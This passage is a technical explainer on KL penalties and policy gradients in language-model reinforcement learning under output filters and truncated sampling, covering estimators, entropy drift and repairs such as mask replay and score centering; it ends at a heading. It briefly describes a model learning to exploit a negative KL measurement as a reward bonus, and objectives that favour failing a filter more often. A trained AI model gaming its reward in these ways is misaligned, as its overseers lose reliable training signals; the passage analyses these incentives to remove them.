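The divergence of the original policy from the reference measures how far training has moved the model itself. It is the relevant divergence for forgetting and for how the model will behave if someone removes or bypasses the filter. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely followed the KL divergence between the initial and trained policies (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. They averaged over samples from the initial policy, whereas the usual penalty averages over samples from the policy being trained. To estimate the divergence in the usual penalty's direction, an operator can compute k1 on every sample drawn, including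 those the filter rejects.

The divergence of the filtered policy from the reference measures how unusual the delivered outputs are for the model that training started from. This matters when a reward model learned from the reference policy's outputs, because it may score very different outputs unreliably. The estimate is the average k1 over accepted outputs minus log Z, which can be estimated from retry counts.

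Filtering both sides isolates what training has changed for people who were already using the filtered system. This needs neither acceptance probability separately, since

KL(filtered policy ‖ filtered reference) = average k1 + ln(Z_ref/Z)

and the average of π_ref(x)/π(x) over accepted samples already estimates Z_ref/Z. In the second row of the table, that average would be 5, and −1.61 + ln 5 = 0. The method works best while the two policies are still similar. Once they are far apart, a few outputs with enormous ratios dominate the average, and a modest sample will probably miss them.

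The two filtered divergences are equivalent as training penalties because they differ by −log Z_ref, which training can't change. Their reported values can still differ greatly, as the first row shows (2.30 and 0). Neither covers rejected outputs, so if training makes those more dangerous without changing the accepted ones, both stay constant and only the unfiltered divergence rises.

### Training as Bayesian inference

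Filtering a model after training can be harmless. As in the analysis behind BOND, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / C

where r is the reward and C makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well it explains the evidence, then rescales the result. Here the reference policy is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its distribution close to this posterior. Statisticians call this procedure variational inference.

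In the Bayesian view of KL-penalised training, a yes-or-no filter is one more piece of evidence. Before normalisation, it multiplies the probabilities of accepted outputs by 1 and those of rejected outputs by 0. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, training to the exact optimum and then filtering gives the same distribution as maximising the reward minus the KL penalty over distributions that give rejected outputs zero probability. In both cases, the probabilities of accepted outputs are proportional to π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β).

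In the drinks example, the original model is the reference and β = 1. The filter rejects alcohol, but the reward model gives beer the highest score.

| Output | Reference | Reward | Optimum | Optimum after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 0.500 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.551 |
| "juice" | 0.150 | 1 | 0.128 | 0.449 |
| "beer" | 0.300 | 2 | 0.698 | 0 |
| "gin" | 0.050 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |

Filtering the reference first gives 0.769 for tea and 0.231 for juice. Multiplying juice by e and rescaling again gives 0.551 for tea and 0.449 for juice. The high reward for beer doesn't change what users receive, but it slows the system by lowering the acceptance probability from 0.65 to 0.29, which raises the average number of draws from 1.5 to 3.5.

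Real training stops short of the exact optimum, and filtering can magnify the remaining error. If the trained policy diverges from π* by ε, the filtered policy can diverge from the filtered optimum by up to ε/Z. A gap of 0.05 nats stays small when nearly all outputs pass the filter, but it could grow to 5 nats when the acceptance probability is 1%, because training may have fitted the rejected 99% of outputs well and the accepted 1% badly.

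The result also depends on the penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the single output with the highest reward. In the example, that would be "beer", and the filter would reject every draw. The result does not hold for best-of-n either, because filtering before selection changes the outputs' ranks.

### Reward after the filter, penalty before it

Now suppose the filter operates during training. The system retries until an output passes, and the reward model scores only the output that passed. The penalty, however, covers the whole unfiltered policy:

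average reward of accepted outputs − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This could easily happen in a system where one program handles retries and scoring while another computes the KL penalty. The divergence splits into three parts:

1. the divergence between the two acceptance rates, Z ln(Z/Z_ref) + (1 − Z) ln[(1 − Z)/(1 − Z_ref)]
2. Z × KL(filtered policy ‖ filtered reference)
3. (1 − Z) × the corresponding divergence for rejected outputs

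Rejected outputs never affect the reward, so the best policy leaves their relative proportions unchanged, which makes the third part zero. The problem is in the second part, where the penalty for changing the accepted outputs is multiplied by Z. A policy whose outputs pass the filter less often therefore has a smaller penalty for the same change in what users receive.

For example, suppose β = 1, Z_ref = 0.5, and the two accepted outputs are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 0 and 1. For a fixed Z, the best policy gives the output with reward 1 a share e^(1/Z) / (1 + e^(1/Z)) of the total probability of accepted outputs.

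| Z | Share of the better output | Penalty | Objective | KL(filtered policy ‖ filtered reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.164 | 0.717 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 92.4% | 0.190 | 0.734 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 0.245 | 0.720 | 0.54 |

Lowering the acceptance probability from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the objective from 0.717 to 0.734. The objective peaks at about 0.39, and below that the loss from changing the acceptance rate exceeds the gain. If the trainer computed the penalty on the filtered policy, the better output would have a 73.1% share and the divergence would be 0.11 nats, whatever the value of Z. The mismatch therefore weakens the penalty even before the policy learns to fail more often.

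Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives the general rule for the best acceptance probability:

Z/(1 − Z) = [Z_ref/(1 − Z_ref)] × exp(−KL(filtered policy ‖ filtered reference))

The effect is mild in the example because two outputs leave little room to diverge, but long texts leave much more. If the accepted outputs had moved by 10 nats and the reference acceptance rate were one half, the optimal acceptance rate would be about 1 in 22,000. The measured penalty would be only 0.69 nats, because nearly all of the policy's samples would be rejected outputs in their original proportions. In practice, a retry cap or the compute needed for sampling would stop training long before then, but the objective would still favor lower acceptance rates.

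Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for users of its reinforcement learning library, warns of a related incentive that has appeared in practice. Top-k sampling and a minimum output length can both make the measured KL negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. The FAQ says that a model can often learn to exploit this more easily than it can learn the actual task. A minimum length is enforced by masking the end marker. Suppose the reference gives the end marker a probability of 10% at some position and the policy raises this to 99%, keeping the other tokens in proportion. The sampler must still pick another token, whose log-ratio is ln(0.01/0.9) = −4.5. Twenty such positions add up to −90, which adds 9 units of reward if β = 0.1. (The FAQ describes the policy lowering the end marker's probability, but that would make the log-ratio positive.) The FAQ advises sampling during training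 with no truncation and no minimum length.

If a filter rejects whole outputs, the trainer can remove the incentive by applying the reward and the KL penalty to the same policy, either filtered or unfiltered. If both apply to the filtered policy, the objective doesn't depend on Z, and a small penalty for each extra draw will discourage waste. If both apply to every draw, the result from the previous section holds and filtering can wait until after training, but the trainer must also assign rewards to outputs that the filter will reject. With β = 1, lowering those rewards by 4.6 has the same effect on the optimum as a filter that lets such outputs through 1% of the time, since e^(−4.6) is about 0.01.

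### Unbiased estimates with biased gradients

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient, even without a filter. Changing the parameters alters both the log-ratio of each output and how often each output appears. Software that differentiates the estimate treats the samples as fixed, so it leaves out the change in how often each output appears.

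The gradient of k1 is the gradient of ln π(x), which averages to zero because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to one. Adding k1 to the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k3 averages to that of the opposite divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and this average comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce variance. The estimator k2, half the squared log-ratio, gives a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its average gradient is correct.

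Penalizing the opposite divergence changes the optimal policy. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. The intended policy gives the worse output 0.005% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the optimal policy with k3 in the loss.

A trainer can instead subtract the estimate from the reward as a plain number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then optimizes the reduced reward. Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Subtracting k1 from the reward is the only one of the four combinations with an unbiased gradient, and it gave the best results. Adding k3 to the loss, as GRPO does, gave stable training but lower accuracy. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were higher than with k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on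 mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and Llama's were higher by 16% and 4%. Adding k1 to the loss made some runs unstable, and subtracting k3 from the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every penalty strength.

None of these experiments used an output filter, but the same algebra gives the gradients when only accepted outputs reach the trainer. The main change is that the probabilities of accepted outputs sum to Z instead of one, and Z can change during training.

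| Use of the estimator | Average gradient, all samples | Average gradient, accepted samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, with the prompt's average subtracted | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(filtered policy ‖ reference) |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | ln Z, so the penalty lowers acceptance |
| k2 in the loss | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(filtered policy ‖ reference), plus the average k1 times the gradient of ln Z |
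| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Z_ref/Z times KL(filtered reference ‖ filtered policy), plus a pull of Z back towards Z_ref |

The first row is another case where filtering does little harm. The missing −log Z is the same for every accepted answer to a prompt, so subtracting the prompt's average removes it. Shah and colleagues used a baseline like this, comparing each of five answers with the average of the other four. A trainer who did the same with five accepted answers would see the wrong KL, but the updates would follow the filtered policy's correct gradient for both the reward and the penalty. With token masks, the omitted term is the sum of the logarithms of the probability mass kept at each token. This sum differs between outputs, so a policy can still gain by favouring texts where the mask removes a lot of probability.

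If samples have passed a filter that nobody has accounted for, k3 may be safer to use in the loss than k1 or k2, because of the pull in the last row.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's corrected estimate

Samples can also come from the wrong distribution because the policy has changed since it wrote them. Large training systems generate a big batch of outputs and then update the model several times on parts of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, corrects for this by multiplying k3 by an importance ratio for each token:

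corrected estimate = [π(token) / π_old(token)] × k3

π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Averaging over samples from π_old cancels the ratio's denominator and leaves the average of k3 over the current policy's next-token distribution, which is the KL divergence at that position. The ratio also depends on the parameters, so differentiating the product includes the effect that differentiating k3 alone leaves out, and the gradient is unbiased too.

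The correction matters most for tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference. The k3 gradient multiplies the gradient of the token's logprob by a weight of 1 − π_ref/π. For a token with a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the current policy, this weight is −999, so the update strongly raises the token's probability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy, unstable training and worsening samples to such updates. With the correction, the weight is (π/π_old) × ln(π/π_ref). If the token had a probability of 0.001 under the old policy that sampled it, the new weight is 0.1 × (−6.9) = −0.69.

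DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength depends on the subject. In mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results.

The corrected estimate doesn't account for a filter on whole outputs. If the policy, the old policy and the reference are identical, k3 is zero for every sample, so the corrected estimate is also zero, even if the filter rejects 90% of outputs. Reweighting accepted samples also can't show what has happened to rejected ones. For top-p and top-k sampling, DeepSeek reapplies the sampler's token masks during training.

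Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, point out that DeepSeek's ratio both adjusts for old samples and reverses the direction of the gradient. They separate these two functions. Multiplying k3 by π/π, with the denominator held constant during differentiation, leaves its value unchanged but gives the correct gradient. A second ratio, also held constant, then adjusts for old samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. It notes that the k2 gradient also becomes biased once the samples are out of date.

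These corrections work one token at a time, and the sum of the token-level gradients isn't the gradient of the divergence between whole outputs. Tang and Munos explain that an early token affects which later positions the model reaches, and token-level losses leave out this effect. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Shah and colleagues got their best results with the whole-output version of the penalty, on answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Zhang and Ba argue that in long reasoning texts this version penalises each token for everything that follows it, and they recommend the token-level version. In their tests on questions that require a search engine, a method with a whole-output penalty scored 10.6% on average and ordinary GRPO scored 31.2%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the KL term may not explain the whole gap.

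### Summing over tokens

Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token, also reduces sampling error. Amini and colleagues show that this lowers the variance of both the estimate and its gradient. A mask on the current token then doesn't affect the calculation, although the preceding text still comes from the filtered system.

Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so two methods from 2026 sum the KL divergence over only the k most probable tokens. Wang, Jin and colleagues (*Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*) ignore the remaining tokens and use importance ratios to adjust for old samples. Zhang and Ba estimate the remainder from one extra token drawn from outside the top k. They take both the top k and the extra token from the sampling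 policy before any truncation, because a truncated sampler could never supply the tokens the estimate needs.

The first version of Zhang and Ba's estimator had the correct value but a biased gradient, and the bias was exactly the gradient of the top k tokens' total probability. Training with it would have moved probability away from those tokens, much as the mismatched objective moves probability away from accepted outputs. Zhang and Ba derived a term that removes the bias, then tested leaving the bias in as a way to keep the model's outputs varied. On the search questions, the average score was 36.4% with the unbiased gradient and 42.5% with the biased one.

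## Policy gradients and probability ratios under truncated sampling

The training objective combines the KL penalty with a reward, which reinforcement learning raises by following policy gradients. These weight the gradient of each output's logprob by how good the output was. If the outputs are sampled with truncation but the trainer computes logprobs for the full policy, every update can contain an extra term that raises or lowers the probability of the tokens that truncation keeps. Importance ratios, the usual correction for samples from the wrong distribution, remove almost none of this term.

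### The policy gradient and its baseline

The gradient of the average reward has a simple form:

gradient of average reward = average of R(x) × ∇ ln π(x)

Here R is the reward, ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters, and the average is over samples from π. Statisticians call ∇ ln π(x) the score of x, which is unrelated to the scores a reward model gives. The score of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' scores.

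For a single token, we can write the score in terms of logits. Raising the logprob of the drawn token raises its own logit by one minus its probability and lowers every other token's logit by that token's probability. In the toy vocabulary for "The sky is", where "blue", "clear", "grey" and "falling" have probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, drawing "blue" with a reward of 1 raises its logit by 0.356 and lowers the other three by 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. (The trainer multiplies all these changes by a small step size.)

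With a constant reward, the changes cancel when averaged over draws from the policy. "Grey" is drawn 8.7% of the time, and each time its logit rises by 0.913. Each of the other 91.3% of draws lowers it by 0.087. The same holds for any policy, because the average score is the sum of π × ∇π/π, which is the gradient of the total probability. That gradient is zero because the total is always 1.

This is why trainers can subtract a baseline from the reward, which makes individual gradient estimates less noisy without changing their average. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is called the advantage. Strictly, the baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to, but the group average includes that answer's own reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that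 this does little harm. Using the group average instead of the average reward of the other answers multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and a higher learning rate can make up for that.

### Drift under truncated sampling

Suppose the sampler uses top-2 truncation, but the trainer still differentiates the full policy's logprobs. With a constant reward of 1, the updates no longer average to zero.

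| Token | Policy | Top-2 sampler | Average change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 0.644 | 0.731 | +0.087 |
| "clear" | 0.237 | 0.269 | +0.032 |
| "grey" | 0.087 | 0 | −0.087 |
| "falling" | 0.032 | 0 | −0.032 |

Each change is the sampler's probability minus the policy's. In general, if α is the kept mass, a kept token has probability π/α under the sampler, and the average score is

sum over kept tokens of (π/α) × ∇π/π = ∇α/α = ∇ ln α

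A constant positive advantage thus trains the model to put more probability on the tokens that truncation keeps. A constant negative one moves probability to tokens that the sampler can't draw. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this push drift. They split the average update after any given beginning of an answer into two parts:

average update = average reward × average score + covariance of reward and score

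The first part is the drift. The second is the useful signal, since only the covariance depends on which token led to which reward.

When a filter rejects whole outputs, subtracting the prompt's average reward removes the drift, because the first part of the sum becomes zero. Truncation acts at every token, and one baseline per prompt can't match the average reward at all of them. Suppose half of the answers to a problem are correct overall, but 90% are after a good first step and 10% after a bad one. The average advantage is then +0.4 after the good step and −0.4 after the bad one. As Marek and Ryabinin point out, training moves the model towards the sampler after the good step and away from it after the bad one, whether or not the next token matters for the answer.

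A model that copied a fixed sampler would eventually match it, so the copying would be harmless. In reinforcement learning, the sampler is a distorted copy of the model being trained and receives its new parameters after each update, so the same error can build up. Marek and Ryabinin tested this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with a sampler whose weights they had slightly perturbed. When the sampler received each update, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with the group average subtracted from the rewards. When the sampler stayed fixed, only rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training.

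### The score of the filtered policy

The drift disappears if the trainer differentiates the distribution that produced the samples. On the kept tokens, the sampler's logprob is ln π − ln α, and we have just seen that ∇ ln α is the average score over sampled tokens. This gives the score identity:

score under the filtered policy = original score − average original score over filtered samples

For "blue", the original score is (0.356, −0.237, −0.087, −0.032) across the four logits. Subtracting the average changes in the table leaves (0.269, −0.269, 0, 0). A reward for "blue" now raises its logit, lowers that of "clear", the other token the sampler could have drawn, and leaves those of "grey" and "falling" unchanged. The corrected scores average to zero over the sampler's draws, so a constant baseline no longer biases the gradient.

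The identity also holds for whole outputs, with the acceptance probability Z in place of α. The trainer can calculate the average score exactly for truncated tokens, but has to estimate it from accepted samples for whole outputs.

### Why importance ratios fail here

The importance ratio is a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the truncated sampler. For a kept token, this is π divided by π/α, which equals α, the total probability the policy assigns to the kept tokens. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with top-k sampling the ratio therefore equals this kept mass and can never exceed one.

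In the toy example, the ratio is 0.88 for both "blue" and "clear". Multiplying by it shrinks the average change for "grey" from −0.087 to −0.077, which is still negative. With looser truncation, the kept mass is closer to 1 and the ratio removes an even smaller fraction of the drift.

A different weight wouldn't help either. Every draw of "blue" or "clear" lowers the logit of "grey" by 0.087 times the weight. In untruncated sampling, occasional draws of "grey" balance this, but a truncated sampler never draws "grey", so there are no such draws to upweight. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove that the average change in the logits is zero only if every weight is zero, even when negative weights are allowed.

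The same paper shows that using probability ratios for whole outputs can be worse than using no ratios. For a truncated output, the ratio is the product of the probability masses kept at each token. The same product corrects for grammar masks when the target is the filtered policy. Using this ratio as a training weight favours early tokens that lead to positions where truncation removes little. In a two-token example with a constant reward, one update lowered the policy's entropy by 0.0080 per unit of step size without ratios and by 0.0042 with token-level ratios, but raised it by 0.0299 with whole-output ratios.

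Probability ratios fail to correct for truncation because importance sampling requires the sampler to be able to produce everything the policy can. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned truncation off in their *Stale but Stable* experiments to meet this condition. Ratios work when every token keeps some probability. For example, if the only mismatch is a sampling temperature of 0.7, exact ratios remove the drift.

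Probability ratios also correct, at the token level, for small numerical differences between the program that samples and the program that trains. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the standard remedy. The correction adds noise, because a rare token on which the two programs disagree can get a very large ratio. On one trained model, the paper's bound on the squared error of the gradient was over 20 times as large with exact ratios as the equivalent bound without correction. Most systems therefore cap the ratio, which brings back some bias.

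### Raw and processed logprobs

Anyone training with probability ratios needs to know which logprobs the serving software returns. Since its version 1 engine, vLLM has by default returned raw logprobs, computed from the model's output before temperature, penalties and truncation. A setting can change this to processed logprobs, computed after all of these steps, or to raw or processed logits.

For "blue" with top-2 sampling, the raw logprob is −0.44 and the processed one is −0.31. If the trainer compares its own logprob with the raw value, the ratio is exactly 1, as if no tokens had been removed. With the processed value, the ratio is 0.88, which reveals the truncation but doesn't correct for it.

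The average ratio can serve as a check for truncation. If the sampler could draw every token, the ratio would average 1 over its samples, however much the two distributions differed. With processed logprobs and truncation, it averages the kept mass. A long-run average clearly below 1 suggests that the sampler removed tokens to which the trainer still assigns probability. An average of 1 is evidence against this only if the logprobs are processed.

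*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes how this difference disrupted training at the software company ServiceNow. Its reinforcement learning system, PipelineRL, relied on processed logprobs, but vLLM returned raw ones after the team moved from version 0.8.5 to 0.18.1, with the new engine. The reward, entropy, measured KL and share of updates clipped for having ratios too far from 1 soon diverged from those of a reference run on the old version.

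Switching to processed logprobs brought the average ratio back to almost exactly 1, but the training curves still didn't match. The team needed three more fixes:

1. They turned off two new default settings, one that reused stored computations for repeated text and one that changed how the engine scheduled requests.
2. They changed how the engine loaded new weights while it was still generating answers, to copy the old version's behaviour.
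3. They computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, as the trainer did.

The wrong kind of logprob was thus only one of several causes. The team first suspected that the training objective needed a correction for mismatched samples. They thought that adding one too early could have compensated for errors in the serving software and made the results harder to interpret.

In the vLLM forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a developer reported worse training after an upgrade and noticed that processed logprobs now included the effect of top-k and top-p truncation. Exporting the logprobs before truncation made no apparent difference to the reward, so the developer thought something else was the cause.

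### The sign law

Wang and colleagues study how drift affects entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is the average of −ln π over the policy's own draws, which is 0.95 nats in the toy example. Practitioners watch it during training because the model stops trying new approaches if entropy collapses, and the answers turn into noise if entropy grows without limit.

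A sampler is sharper than the policy if the ratio of its probability to the policy's never falls as tokens become more probable under the policy. Top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1 are all sharper. By the sign law, a constant positive advantage lowers entropy with a sharper sampler, and a constant negative advantage raises it. Samplers flatter than the policy, such as temperatures above 1, reverse both effects. A temperature above 1 followed by truncation is neither sharper nor flatter, so the direction of the entropy change depends on the policy.

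Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. In the toy example this threshold is 0.39, so only "blue" is above it. The drift for a positive advantage raises the logit of "blue" and lowers those of "grey" and "falling", all of which reduce entropy. It also raises the logit of "clear", which increases entropy slightly. Overall, entropy falls by 0.039 per unit of step size and advantage. The proof shows that, for a positive advantage, the net effect of truncation is always to lower entropy, then extends this result to every other sharper sampler by treating it as a mixture of truncations. Because the proof covers the average effect of one small step, it gives the direction of the change, but the size in a real model has to be measured by experiment.

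Advantages in a group add up to zero, so it isn't obvious where a constant advantage could come from. The answer lies in the lengths of the answers. Many trainers give every token the same weight, which makes long answers count for more. The paper defines the net advantage, N, as the average advantage weighted by length. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 300. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and

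N = (100 × 0.5 − 300 × 0.5) / 400 = −0.25

Wrong answers are often longer, so N is usually negative, and with truncated sampling this raises entropy.

A second source of drift remains even when N is zero. Failed answers tend to pass through positions where the model is less confident and truncation has a stronger effect, so negative advantages coincide with larger drift. This again raises entropy. In three batches from a 9-billion-parameter model, the net advantage accounted for 66% to 78% of the total when over-length answers counted as failures.

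### Dropping or failing over-length answers

Training systems cap the length of answers, and an answer cut off at the cap has no result to check. Some systems count it as a failure and train on it. Others drop it from the update, often after including its zero reward in the group average. Suppose the 300-token answer above was cut off. Counting it as a failure gives N = −0.25. Dropping it after computing the average leaves only the correct answer, which has an advantage of +0.5, so N = +0.5. Dropping it before computing the average would give the correct answer an advantage of zero, so N would be zero.

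Wang and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 16 math problems, with a cap of 2,048 tokens per answer. About 30% of the answers reached the cap, and another 7% ended early without a result. The truncated sampler applied top-k with k = 20, then top-p with p = 0.95. Before every update, the researchers measured the entropy of the full policy on the same 64 texts. The table shows how fast the entropy changed over 15 steps, in thousandths of a nat per step.

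| Treatment of over-length answers | N | Truncated | No truncation | Truncated, trainer renormalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | +0.30 | −9.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Failed, with N set to zero | 0 | +2.4 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Failed | −0.08 | +11.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

Under truncation, dropping the answers lowered entropy and failing them raised it. The difference nearly disappeared without truncation. It also disappeared when the sampler truncated but the trainer divided each probability by the kept mass, so truncation does no damage here if the trainer accounts for it. At a temperature of 1.2 without truncation, the effects reversed, as the law predicts. Dropping the answers raised entropy by 21.5, and failing them lowered it by 11.6.

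With exact token-level importance ratios, 98% of the difference between the two rules remained. This fits the theory, since the average kept mass was 0.99. Reusing each batch for four updates with clipped ratios, a common way to save computation, made the difference about seven times as large. Even mild truncation, with top-p at 0.99, produced 28% of the difference seen with the main sampler.

Entropy responds more strongly in some models than in others. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from a different model family, changed in the same directions and had a similar amount of calculated drift, but the difference between the rules was only about an eighth as large.

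### Effects on accuracy

The next experiment started with a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model already trained for 20 steps with truncation and no correction. Wang and colleagues trained it for ten more steps with different corrections, running each version four times. In every version, they counted answers over the length limit as failures and penalised long answers. They used truncated sampling in every test, however the model had been trained.

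| Training | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | 75.3% | 85.0% | 36.9% | +0.215 |
| Truncated, N set to zero | 83.5% | 92.4% | 48.8% | +0.016 |
| Truncated, trainer renormalises | 84.2% | 91.5% | 50.0% | +0.035 |
| No truncation | 84.0% | 92.2% | 49.6% | +0.007 |

The model solved 78.7% of the held-out problems at the start, so uncorrected training made it worse. Accuracy was higher with renormalising than with no correction in all four runs, by an average of 8.8 points before rounding, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.1. Part of the gain may be recovery from the 20 uncorrected steps that came first. The starting accuracy is uncertain by a few points because it comes from a single evaluation.

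The differences between the corrections are clearer in longer runs on the 2B model. The table gives averages over two or three runs, which started at an accuracy of about 46% and an entropy of 0.30.

| Training, 2B model | Accuracy at step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, no correction | 28% | 0% | stopped | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Failed, N set to zero | 56% | 23% | 22% | 4.5 to 6.5 |
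| Dropped, no correction | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.07 |
| Failed, both sources of drift cancelled | 63% | 67% | 69% | 0.20 to 0.29 |
| Trainer renormalises | 56% | 62% | 69% | 0.21 to 0.26 |
| Failed, N set to zero, no truncation | 58% | 66% | 70% | 0.22 to 0.26 |

Setting N to zero delayed the explosion of entropy by only 17 or 18 steps, because the second source of drift remained and reinforced itself. Pushing probability towards discarded tokens flattens the policy, so top-k discards more probability at the next step and the push gets stronger. In a simplified model with k equally likely top tokens and many equally unlikely others, the discarded mass x changes at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), which is 72 times as fast at 30% as at 3%. A pull towards the kept tokens sharpens the policy and so weakens over time, which may explain why dropping over-length answers did far less damage.

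Top-p sampling discards at most 1 − p of the probability mass, which limits the drift per step. With top-p at 0.95 and no top-k, entropy peaked between 1.4 and 1.7 nats and then fell.

The runs that cancelled both sources of drift used a baseline that gives more weight to long answers and to answers whose positions truncation affects most. This baseline doesn't change the trainer's logprobs, so it may suit a system where only the advantages are easy to change. It cancels the effect on entropy for each group as a whole, whereas renormalising removes the drift at every position.

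### Comparing the repairs

The simplest fix is to sample without truncation during training, as Yang and colleagues did. The trainer and sampler then cover the same tokens, so there is no need to record which tokens the sampler kept. However, the sampler will occasionally draw very improbable tokens, which truncation is meant to prevent. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling, with a correction for the truncation, helped its model keep to one language.

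DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a correction called Keep Sampling Mask. The sampler records which tokens were kept after truncation at each position, and the trainer masks all the others before computing probabilities. This method, mask replay, removes the drift exactly, by the score identity. The trainer can instead recompute the kept tokens from its own logits. When Wang and colleagues did this, about 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set because of small numerical differences, so they added those tokens back.

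Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which keeps the original logprob and subtracts the average score under the sampler's distribution. For truncation, the result is the right-hand side of the score identity, so it produces the same gradient as mask replay. When Wang and colleagues implemented both methods, the gradients differed only by rounding error.

Score centering also removes drift from other mismatches, such as those caused by a sampler that stores its weights at low precision to run faster. Storing the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take too much space, so Marek and Ryabinin record those of the 128 most probable tokens and estimate the rest from the trainer. The correction covers truncation only if the recorded logprobs are processed ones. With raw logprobs from an otherwise identical model, the sampler and trainer appear to agree and the correction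 is zero. In tests with low-precision samplers and models of up to 30 billion parameters, score centering matched or outperformed methods based on importance ratios, and its lead grew as precision fell.

*Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should improve the sampler, because users receive its answers, and treats the trainer as a tool for estimating the sampler's gradient. The method replaces the trainer's logits with the ones the sampler recorded, but the gradient still flows through the trainer's own calculation. The paper proves that replaying the logits alone is equivalent to score centering over the whole vocabulary. If the drawn token has advantage A, both methods change its logit by A(1 − p) and every other token's logit by −Ap, where p is the sampler's probability for the token whose logit is being changed. The paper describes Keep Sampling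 Mask as a replay of the truncation mask alone.

The full method also replays the model's internal activations. It was tested on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, together with a rule that gives less weight to tokens where the trainer's and sampler's activations differ. A 4-billion-parameter model with a low-precision sampler solved 55.9% of the test puzzles after 600 steps with this combination, compared with 45.6% with score centering. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods reached the same final reward, but score centering reached it sooner.

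Replaying activations can require storing 370 GiB of data for a batch of 256 answers at the 8,192-token limit, though the system moved the data during other computations and trained about as fast as score centering. Aghajohari and colleagues tested low precision, perturbed weights and outdated samplers, but not truncation. If truncation is the only mismatch, replaying activations doesn't help, because the two programs would compute the same ones anyway.

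| Repair | What the sampler must record | Other mismatches it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | Nothing | None |
| Mask replay | The kept tokens | None |
| Score centering | Processed logprobs of the top tokens | Drift from low precision and other differences |
| Sampler Replay | Logits and internal activations | The same, and errors in the gradient from differing activations |

None of these methods works well by itself on very old samples. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 updates, both score centering and Sampler Replay failed unless the trainer also gave less weight to the most mismatched tokens. For score centering, capped importance ratios were enough to prevent the failure on one of two tasks. Ratios are therefore still useful alongside the other methods to correct the mismatch that comes from outdated weights.

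With truncation, the last three repairs all train the filtered policy. In the toy example, a reward for "blue" left the logits of "grey" and "falling" unchanged. At each position, training gives the model no direct information about the tokens that truncation removed. If someone later samples from the model without truncation, those tokens can appear again, with probabilities that were never directly tested during training.

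### How common the problem is

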